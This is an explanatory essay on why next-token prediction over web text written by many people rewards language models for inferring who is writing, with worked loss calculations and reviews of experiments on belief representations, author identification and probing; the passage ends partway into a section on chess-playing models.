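# Why training on internet text leads language models to model many writers, and what that means for their likeness to humans

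## What is a language model trained to do, and on whose writing?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers make a language model by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and millions of people wrote it, increasingly with help from software.

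Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a program that predicts everyone's writing has to narrow down whose writing it is continuing, so it can produce the text of many different people without being an average of them or sharing any one person's outlook. Some writers also expect the internal workings of such a program to be unlike human thought. Both conclusions depend on how the program is trained and on what text.

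### The prediction task

Before training starts, software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, which the model reads and predicts. Andreas formally describes a language model as a conditional distribution, p(next token | text so far). To generate text, the program running the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

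Training penalizes the model according to how much probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the document. The penalty is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "soup" 0.1. If the document continues with "coffee", the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. It would have been 0.11 if the model had given "coffee" a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 at a probability of 0.01. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero.

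The training program then uses the error to adjust the parameters. The network computes a raw score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The slope of the loss for each score is the token's probability, minus one if that token actually came next. Here the slopes are +0.6 for "tea", −0.7 for "coffee" and +0.1 for "soup". Moving each score against its slope, by a tenth of the slope's size, raises "coffee" from 30% to nearly 33% and lowers the loss to 1.12. In a real network the scores depend on all the parameters, so the program works backward through the network to calculate a slope for each parameter, then moves each one slightly against its slope. This procedure is called gradient descent. The same parameters serve every document, so an adjustment made on a recipe blog also slightly changes the predictions for a court transcript.

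Over many documents, this procedure pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If 70% of the documents that contain those words go on with "tea" and 30% with "coffee", the lowest average loss the model can achieve from those words alone is 0.61, which requires probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. Favouring either drink more than the documents do would raise the average loss. For example, probabilities of 0.99 for "tea" and 0.01 for "coffee" would raise it to 1.39.

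### Base models and chatbots

Developers call this first and longest phase pre-training, and a model that has had no other training is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that companies build base models, despite having no use for document continuation itself, because accurate prediction requires considerable competence. For example, to continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" accurately, a model needs some method of multiplication.

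Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot whose default character is called the Assistant. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and use example answers and rewards to adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. This phase is comparatively short. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its openly documented model of that name, puts pre-training at about 47 of the 56 days that the largest model took, and post-training at about nine. The phases aren't cleanly separated, though. Late in pre-training, the Olmo team mixed in question-and-answer pairs and examples of instruction following, so even the base model had some practice at being an assistant.

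Post-training also makes language models worse at predicting ordinary text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that chat-tuned models were consistently worse at this than the base models they came from, and retraining them on text prediction did not close the gap. Claims about what pre-training produces therefore apply first to base models, and extending them to chatbots requires further evidence.

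### Who wrote the training text

Most companies don't disclose exactly what data they train their models on. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists the usual sources as Common Crawl (a non-profit archive of billions of web pages), code repositories, digitised books and academic papers. Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose makers have published the training data. Its pre-training data contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. Most of the rest come from mathematical web pages and papers. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

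"Web pages" include many kinds of writing. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by the kind of page it came from. They used a small classifier trained to reproduce the labels of a much larger language model. It matched the larger model on about 92% of the pages which that model labeled with high confidence, so the smaller shares below are rough. The right-hand column explains the categories.

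| Kind of page | Share of the text | What usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | One person, on their own experiences and opinions |
| Product page | 11.5% | A company, often by filling in a template |
| News article | 9.0% | A journalist and editors |
| Comment section or forum | 8.3% | Many people on a single page |
| Content listing, such as search results or a sitemap | 7.9% | Mostly software |
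| Academic writing | 2.7% | Usually several authors |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | Speakers, by way of a transcriber |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | Marketers and their software |
| Structured data, such as tables and datasheets | 2.1% | Mostly software |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | An author, often in the voices of characters |

About 14.7 million websites in the sample contributed a thousand pages or fewer each, and only 18,500 contributed more. These counts give only a rough idea of how many writers were included. Some training text is by writers who died long ago. *Common Corpus* (2025), an open collection, includes 199 billion tokens of out-of-copyright American newspapers and 27 billion tokens of books in Latin.

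Developers also filter the text they collect. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded those that looked like spam, were the wrong length, were repetitive or were not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. After this kind of cleaning, most teams apply a "quality" filter, and the choice of filter affects whose writing remains. Wettig and colleagues measured two in common use. One raised encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% of the text to 15.2% and nearly eliminated user reviews. The other raised comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4% and cut product pages from 11.5% to 2.8%. The second filter selects text that resembles a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and *Olmo 3* uses much the same method.

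Machines shape the selection of text, and they increasingly write it too. Some of it is machine translation, which is not new. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) labels 3.3% of its English web data as machine-translated. AI-generated text is newer and more common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors over 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' error rates. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and personal sites. These figures imply a share of roughly 11% at the end of 2024, when Olmo 3's web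 collection stops, and that collection also covers many earlier years. A corpus gathered today would contain a good deal more AI text. These estimates cover pages before any filtering, so they don't measure the share of AI text in a given model's training data.

Developers also add machine-written text to training data on purpose. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's 10.6-trillion-token corpus, which supplements human-written code with synthetic code summaries, explanations and translations between programming languages.

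Much of human language is missing from the training data, especially ordinary conversation. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* points out that unscripted conversation makes up the vast majority of speech, and that models have minimal access to it. The transcripts in the table above are of interviews, court hearings, films, podcasts and lectures, where people mostly speak for an audience. The essay compares this with Latin, where one man, Cicero, wrote a tenth of what survives. His works contain 70% of the surviving uses of the Roman word for "republic", which has made the Romans look more attached to their republic than they may have been. Private writing is mostly missing too, partly by design, since the Olmo team removed documents such as bank statements from its PDFs.

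Training text also leaves out much of what writers think. A finished page doesn't show the sentences its writer deleted or most of the reasons for the writer's choices. Andreas stresses that a model in training gets no direct evidence of a writer's state of mind. Anything it learns about a writer's beliefs and aims must come from their effects on the text.

### The argument in five premises

With the task and the text in view, the argument runs as follows.

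1. The loss counts every document in the training set. A model that predicted one sort of writer superbly and the rest badly would have a high average loss. "Every" needs a qualification, because developers set the weights. In Olmo 3's mix the mathematical web pages appear more than four times over on average, while close to half of the available web text does not appear at all.

2. The documents come from many writers, who differ in what they believe, what they know and how they put things. Some of them are organisations or programs.

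3. Knowing the writer improves prediction. If something earlier in the text separated the tea drinkers from the coffee drinkers perfectly, a model that used the clue could bring its average loss in the example from 0.61 down to zero.

4. Some text can be predicted only from stored facts. After "The capital of Mongolia is", no insight into the writer's character will produce the next word.

5. The speaker changes, both between documents and within them. A forum thread or an interview may switch voices every few lines, and to continue it well a model has to switch as well.

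The many-writers claim is therefore that pre-training teaches a model to produce many people's text, rather than giving it one person's beliefs, tastes and habits. Andreas illustrated this with a small experiment based on an imaginary encyclopedia, whose authors came in equal numbers from three groups. One group believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without saying who had written what. Of the articles that the trained model produced, 31% fitted the first group's beliefs, 33% fitted the second's, and 36% could only have come from the third. Each article usually reflected an identifiable set of beliefs, but the set varied between articles, so it makes little sense to ask which one the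 model itself believed.

The toy case is much cleaner than the web, as Andreas says. The first two premises describe the training set-up, but the other three describe what would lower the loss if a model did it. A toy case can't show whether training leads a real network to do these things, so that has to be tested by experiment.

The different-thinking claim, which is stronger, is that the model's internal way of producing all this text is unlike human thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for it in the much-discussed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He pointed out that a predictor has to foresee which mistake a person will make, while the person just makes it. Predicting people is therefore a different and harder task than being one, and it would be surprising if a system trained on that task ended up thinking as humans do.

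The many-writers claim is about what a model can produce, so it does not establish the different-thinking claim, which is about how the model produces it. Two systems could assign exactly the same probability to every token, and so have exactly the same loss, but work differently. One might contain something close to the human machinery of belief, desire and memory, with settings that change from writer to writer, much as a novelist uses one brain for a whole cast. The other might reach the same probabilities through statistical shortcuts that no person has ever used. The many-writers claim would be true of both systems, but the different-thinking claim would be true only of the second. People who accept the many-writers claim do reach different conclusions about how human-like the models are. Andreas explicitly declines to call language models human-like in general, while Marks and colleagues,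 who start from nearly the same account of pre-training, find the assistants built on it "shockingly human-like".

The stronger claim needs additional premises about the inside of the network. One would be that human-like methods predict text less well than some alternative, given the limited computation available for each token. Another would be that gradient descent finds that alternative in practice. Yudkowsky's remarks about difficulty are an argument for the first premise, and he mentions in passing that gradient descent differs from natural selection, which bears on the second. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, doubts that the training task reveals much about the model's workings. He cites a study in which Anthropic researchers looked at how Claude predicts the end of a line of text and found that it rotates helical curves in a six-dimensional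 space. A cell-by-cell description of a typist sensing that the margin is near might sound just as alien, so a comparison with human thinking has to specify the level of description at which the two are supposed to differ.

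## Why does text by many writers reward working out who is writing?

The third premise of the argument is that knowing the writer improves prediction. This follows from the rules of probability whenever writers differ in how they would continue a text, so it doesn't need an experiment. The same rules show how large the improvement is, and that a predictor can get nearly all of it from the text, without a label naming the writer.

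### Prediction with the writer unknown

Suppose that each document comes about in two steps. Chance picks a writer a with probability p(a), and that writer then produces the document x with probability p(x | a). Across the whole corpus, document x turns up with probability

p(x) = Σ p(a) p(x | a),

where the sum runs over every writer. Statisticians call this a mixture.

Now take a document that breaks off partway. The right probability for a next token is the probability of the text with that token added, divided by the probability of the text alone. The mixture formula turns the top of this fraction into Σ p(a) p(text | a) p(next token | text, a). By Bayes' rule, p(a) p(text | a) divided by p(text) is p(a | text), the probability that a is the writer given the text so far. The result is

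p(next token | text) = Σ p(a | text) p(next token | text, a).

Each writer's prediction is weighted by how probable that writer is, given the text so far. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same equation for any kind of hidden variable and labels the two factors "infer latent" and "condition on the latent".

The log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a model with the lowest possible loss would output these weighted predictions. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, stress that this holds for any kind of network, because it follows from the loss alone. The network's outputs have to match those of a predictor that keeps a list of writers, but the network itself need not contain anything like that list.

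A small example shows how much knowing the writer can lower a predictor's loss. Two writers are equally common. One writes "colour" 90% of the time and "color" 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Losses here are in bits, using base-2 logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 on the natural-log scale of the previous section). A predictor that ignores the writer can do no better than giving each spelling a 50% probability, for a loss of 1 bit per choice. A predictor that has a label naming the writer has a loss of 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits the tenth time, an average of 0.47 bits.

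Without the label, a single "colour" raises the probability that the first writer wrote the text from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of another "colour" is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the average loss on the next choice is 0.68 bits. One word gives about 60% of the reduction in loss that the label would give. The average loss falls to 0.59 bits on the third choice and 0.53 on the fourth.

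The total cost of having no label also has a ceiling. Since p(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as the term for the actual writer, p(a) p(x | a). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log p(x) ≤ −log p(x | a) + log 1/p(a).

The left side is the loss of the ideal unlabelled predictor over the whole document, and the first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that has the label. The gap between them is at most log 1/p(a), however long the document is. For two equally common writers this limit is 1 bit, and the first four spelling choices account for 0.92 bits on average. A predictor that ignores the writer incurs an extra 0.53 bits of loss on every choice, or 53 bits over a hundred choices. For a writer responsible for one document in a million, the gap is at most about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token in a thousand-token document.

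In this derivation, a need not stand for a person. The formula works just as well when documents are sorted by topic or genre, and the gain depends on how well the sorting separates the possible continuations. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), for example, assigns each document a hidden context and combines its effect with short-range linguistic patterns that all documents share. Riechers and colleagues describe a hierarchy of things to work out, from language and genre down to author and attitude. The loss therefore rewards inferring anything about a document's origin that helps predict how it continues. The writer's beliefs, knowledge and habits are a large part of this because they tend to persist throughout a document.

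### The encyclopedia experiment, checked by hand

Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia is simple enough that we can compare a trained network with the ideal. It had three types of author. One believed the propositions in A, another those in B, and the third everything in both. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed. The network was a small recurrent one, which read the statements in order and carried forward a hidden state of 512 numbers. Andreas fitted a simple linear classifier to the hidden state at the fifth statement, and it identified the author's type in 98% of new articles.

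How close 98% is to the best possible depends on details of the set-up. If A and B are equally large and share no statements (Andreas says only that they differ), and each statement is an independent random draw from the author's beliefs, an author of the third type draws from A half the time. One statement from A then makes the first type twice as likely as the third, and each further statement from A doubles the odds, which reach 32 to 1 after five statements in total. If statements from both sets appear, the author must be of the third type.

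The ideal guess is therefore wrong only when an author of the third type draws all five statements from the same set. The chance of that is 2 in 32, or 1 in 16. Authors of this type write a third of the articles, so the ideal guess is wrong 1 time in 48 and right 97.9% of the time. On these assumptions, the network's hidden state held nearly all the information in the text about the author's type. Overlap between the two sets would lower this maximum accuracy, and drawing statements without repeats would raise it.

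A classifier can sometimes read off information that a network never uses. To test whether the network used the author's type, Andreas started it from the average hidden state of the first type's articles and had it generate text. The text fitted the first type 89% of the time and the third type the rest of the time. The numbers that record the author's type therefore influence what the network writes, though they don't control it completely.

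Real authors write for a purpose rather than listing their beliefs at random. Andreas represents this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model. A writer from some population has beliefs B and desires D, which lead the writer to form an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U. The training data contain only the utterances, so B, D and I are hidden, as the author's type was in the encyclopedia. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few writers believe rutabagas are sentient, but a plausible continuation depends on what else such a writer would believe.

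In the same example, the model starts generating text with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs. Each token it samples is new evidence about the writer, so once it has produced the word "sentient", its later predictions have to fit someone who would have written that word. Andreas concedes that his account simplifies why people write. It leaves out emotion, text written with no particular message in mind, and text from automatic processes that have no intentions.

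### What small networks learn

Researchers had already used the same mathematics to explain in-context learning, the ability of large models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to their parameters. If the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that pre-training teaches a model to infer a hidden "concept" that governs a whole document, such as the standard form of a short biography, in which nationality follows name, and that the model then infers such a concept from the examples in the prompt.

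Such prompts look odd, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor still reaches the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins take away. This evidence adds up, so the probability of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to that of the right one.

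They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. More examples didn't help when all the training text came from a single concept, or when it consisted of random sequences, even though these included every possible transition between tokens. So the networks learned to infer the source only when the training documents came from several sources, each with its own consistent patterns.

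Riechers and colleagues tested the predicted course of this inference more exactly, using coins in place of writers. Each training sequence recorded the flips of one coin, and the coins had different biases. As they trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, the loss at each position approached the value given by the mixture formula. With a great many coins, the average excess loss from not knowing the coin's bias is about 1/(2n) after n flips, on the natural-log scale, so reading twice as much halves it. For a fair coin, the loss went up at first, because the first flip, whether heads or tails, is evidence of a biased coin. A writer whose habits lie between two common types should likewise be harder to predict for the first few lines.

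While these experiments measure outputs, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), looked inside the network. The researchers trained a transformer on text generated by a small random process with three hidden states. These states are loosely like writers, except that the process keeps moving between them. At every point in the text, an ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state. The three probabilities add up to one, so each set of beliefs corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal. The residual stream is the list of numbers, 64 in this case, that a transformer updates from layer to layer. A linear map from these numbers onto the triangle reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which beliefs went with which text, the fractal disappeared.

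A second process had 36 possible belief states, many of which gave identical next-token probabilities, so beliefs about the hidden state could be distinguished from predictions of the next token. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). The network had kept information that made no immediate difference to its predictions but could improve later ones. In the spelling example, the two writers might agree on the next twenty words, but a predictor that discarded its evidence about which of them was writing would do worse when the word "colour" came up again.

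Shai and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this result. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of over 50,000. They found the beliefs but not the mechanism that updates them. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without storing the beliefs in this linear form. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear form, but the experiments found that gradient descent produced it in these cases.

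### Traits that combine

A model trained on the web could hardly learn about each writer separately. Most sites contribute few pages, so the model can learn little about any one author, and it also has to predict text by people whose writing it has never seen. Traits such as topic, dialect, belief and skill are more useful because the model can learn about each one from everybody who shares it. It can also combine them, so a model that had learned Scottish spelling, beekeeping and legal prose separately could make a fair attempt at a Scottish beekeeper's contract, even if the training data contained no such document.

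Storing beliefs about each trait separately takes much less space than storing beliefs about every combination of traits. Ten traits with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, and a full set of beliefs needs a probability for every one. Separate beliefs need only 20 numbers, two per trait, because the three probabilities for each trait must add up to 1. Storing them separately loses no information if, given the text, learning one trait would reveal nothing more about the others. Otherwise, it loses the connections between traits.

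In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which method networks learn. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged the outputs at each step into one of 432 possible tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Joint beliefs about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, and separate beliefs in 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal state, whereas ideal joint beliefs would have needed 135.

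The networks tended to represent beliefs about the five processes separately, even where this made prediction worse. The researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the processes because an observer can't tell whether a given token is evidence about all of them or none. The networks still settled into using about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later used extra dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Writers' traits are also linked, since dialect goes with place, and place with topic and politics. If large models learn in the same way, they would learn the separate traits early and the connections between them later, perhaps incompletely.

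In much online text, several writers respond to one another. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on artificial agents that read and reacted to one another's outputs. They prove that an ideal observer of such a conversation can keep separate beliefs about each participant without losing information, as long as it sees everything they produce and its initial beliefs about them are independent. The number of dimensions its beliefs can vary in then grows in proportion to the number of participants rather than exponentially. With five agents in a game of "telephone", separate beliefs can vary in 40 dimensions and joint beliefs in 59,048. Ideal joint beliefs would need 124 dimensions to account for 95% of their variation. The trained networks needed about 11, within one of the number for ideal separate beliefs.

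Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the network's belief about one agent in a pair with the belief that a different text would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief. The method did not work for every process they tried. Where it worked, the network could update its belief about one agent without changing its belief about the other, as it would need to do to continue an argument between two people.

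### Approximate inference and missing context

The argument so far describes what the lowest possible loss requires, but real training may not reach it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that on some tasks training fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor. More encouragingly, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that the same training objective can lead a network to learn structure that spans long stretches of a document. Neither result shows how well a particular model infers who is writing.

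Andreas expects models to infer the writer imperfectly, because learning hidden variables without labels is hard. In earlier work on grammar, programs that had to learn sentence structure from raw text often got it wrong, and a few dozen labelled examples helped dramatically. He also cites text from a 2022 version of GPT-3 in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, but two sentences later recalled that her mother always made it for her as a child. Newer models make such mistakes far less often, but the example shows that a model can produce two fluent sentences that no writer with consistent beliefs would write together.

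A low average loss on familiar text doesn't ensure good inference from unusual text, as the experiments of Xie and colleagues on artificial data show. The examples in their prompts were independent, so their order carried no information about the concept, but rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. Accuracy also varied between networks with similar losses: a 12-layer transformer with a loss of 1.33 on held-out text answered 81% of the prompts correctly, while a recurrent network with a loss of 1.35 answered 96%. When the prompts came from concepts that were absent from training, inference failed. The derivation still shows that better inference would lower the loss wherever the continuation depends on the writer, so training pushes toward better inference but doesn't guarantee how good it becomes.

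Another objection is that even a perfect predictor often could not determine a writer's aims and situation, because the text leaves them open. An enthusiastic product review might come from a delighted customer or from someone the company paid. If the two would write the same words from beginning to end, training on the text cannot teach a model to tell them apart, and telling them apart would not lower its loss. Riechers and colleagues make this precise with predictive states, each of which groups together all the texts that have the same probabilities for everything that could follow. An ideal predictor needs to know only which group a text belongs to. Training therefore rewards a model only for inferring differences between writers that show up in their writing, even when other differences, such as whether the reviewer was honest, matter a great deal to the reader.

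In other cases the missing facts do affect the next word. Corielli (2026) argues in *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* that next-token prediction succeeds only if the text carries all the relevant information about the circumstances, and that it typically does not. Suppose a reply on a support forum begins "You need to restart your", and the customer never mentioned a device. If 60% of such customers have phones and 40% have laptops, the ideal predictor assigns 0.6 to "phone" and 0.4 to "laptop". Those probabilities are correct given the text, but a program that draws its answer from them will name the wrong device 48% of the time. The person who wrote the original reply may have known the device from an earlier call, but a model that imitates the reply's confident tone has no access to that call. Corielli regards this as a source of hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language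 models produce, and sees document retrieval and software tools as ways to restore the missing context.

Missing context can also make the inference harder. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's side of an exchange, beliefs about the two agents no longer separated cleanly, and the ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The trained networks went from an average of 16 dimensions to 27. A language model is in a similar position when it reads a forum reply without the original question, because it has to infer who both people are from only the reply.

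## Do trained models in fact work out who is writing?

The networks in the previous section were trained on artificial text from a handful of sources. It is harder to establish whether models trained on human writing make the same inference, because "working out who is writing" covers several abilities. When asked about a text, a model may name its author, or the author's age or home town. A model may also hold such information in its internal state and still answer the question wrongly. Training rewards using the information to predict what comes next. A test of one of these abilities is only weak evidence for the others.

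### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported an early sign of this in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews solely to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. One of its 4,096 internal units turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased.

The researchers tested this unit on film reviews from another site, IMDB. They counted a review as favourable if the unit's final value was above a fixed cut-off, and got 92.3% right. A strong classifier trained on labelled reviews scored 91.9%. Using all 4,096 units raised the score only to 92.9%, so this one unit held almost all the information the network retained about whether a review was favourable.

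The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers held it at its positive or negative extreme, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a favourable sentence. The training reviews had no labels marking them as favourable or unfavourable. The unit's value also rises and falls within a review, so it follows the tone of the current passage as well as the reviewer's overall opinion.

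### Inferring a stranger's traits

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether general-purpose models could infer facts that writers had not meant to disclose. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes of the writers by hand. GPT-4 then guessed these attributes from each profile's comments. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%) and least accurate on income (63%). It scored 86% on location and 78% on age. In an example modelled on the real comments, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

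Human readers assigned the labels, and they could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful readers, who may have been wrong. They still show that the model picks up indirect clues. After software had removed every place name, date, age and number it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, often from regional slang or other context. The largest of Meta's Llama 2 models scored 66% overall, compared with 51% for the smallest.

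### Naming the author

By late 2026 the best models could often name the person who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor their authorship ever became public, so no model could have memorised the answers.

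Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews. The weakest of the five models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so for 5.4%. A random pick from the 3,342 reviewers would be right about once in 3,000 tries, and the models did not have a list of those reviewers. Giving Fable 5.2 a list of 3,672 names raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model named the right reviewer for about nine in ten of the reviews whose reviewer was listed.

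Short texts were harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments. It named the author of 14% of recently published stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Its accuracy also depended heavily on who the writer was.

| Writers | How the researchers sorted them | Least exposed | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | Posts in the same forum over the past year | 2% (none) | 69% (over 500) |
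| Fiction authors | Ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site | 4% (no profile) | 100% (over 10,000) |
| ICML reviewers | The model's own 0–3 rating of how well it knew the name | 0% (rated 0) | 76% (rated 3) |

Fame in the everyday sense explains only part of this. A Reddit user with 500 posts may be unknown outside one forum. Among the ICML reviewers, citation counts correlated only weakly with how often Fable 5.2 recognised someone (0.11). The correlation was stronger for how often the person's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in an open web corpus (0.31). The common factor seems to be how much text by or about a person the model was trained on. A web-trained model evidently learns about many prolific writers as individuals, as well as the traits that writers share.

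A model might also name an author just by knowing who works on a subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers on language processing. Given five keywords for each paper and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author of 76% of the papers. Some of the extra clues are easy to use, such as writers citing their own work. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of those who did not.

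In the same study, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 55% of the time, and Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. Fable 5.2 also named the right company for nearly all texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other laboratories.

A model with web access can identify a writer by searching for facts about them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the direct identifiers. An AI agent with a search engine correctly identified 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. This is a serious threat to privacy, but it shows little about what pre-training teaches, because the agent worked from a summary of facts about each person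 and could look up the rest.

Even without web access, the models in these tests were chatbots answering an explicit question, and some reasoned at length first. More reasoning raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit users it had only a little information about. In pre-training, a model gets no such question and can't write out its reasoning before each token. Researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out what it infers as it reads.

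### Information that a model holds but does not report

Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier like the one Andreas fitted to his network's hidden state. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes to compare what models represent internally with what they answer when asked whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

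Laubrock's scores convert to the chance of ranking a random human text and a random AI text in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. The typical probe reached 83% on short chat messages and over 99% on textbook summaries. The six base models' own answers scored 32–49% on the chats, all worse than guessing, and 47–88% on the textbook summaries. Post-training made the answers worse on average. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt helped most of the models tested, which suggests that part of the problem was how they linked the features of a text to the words "human" and "AI". A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

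Probes can also detect personal traits. Some language models compress the preceding text into a running state of fixed size. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports an attempt to recover writers' traits from such a state, without access to the text, for 300 authors in a synthetic corpus. The age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. The probe's training data included none of the test authors, so the probe could not have succeeded by recognising individuals.

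Whether a network uses such a trait is a separate question. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested this in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot from Meta, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They generated thousands of conversations by having language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class. Each trait had two to four categories, and probes on the chatbot's internal state identified the right one 94–98% of the time.

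For these readings, the researchers added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", which strongly prompts the model to infer the trait. But they also trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, without the added text, and these still scored 91–96%. Chen and colleagues then shifted the model's internal state in the direction that the second set of probes had found. Given pairs of answers to 30 questions per trait, GPT-4 matched each answer to the right kind of user 93–100% of the time. When asked about travel to Hawaii, for example, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

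This is good evidence that the chatbot's representation of the user affects its replies. However, language models played the users, who may therefore be closer to stereotypes than real people are. The chatbot had also been through post-training, which may have strengthened any tendency to adapt to the user.

### Using the information to predict

Chess gives a cleaner test, because the next move in a game record depends on how good the players are. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter transformer to predict the records of 16 million human games, one character at a time. The model had no access to the rules or the players' ratings, and it had no post-training.

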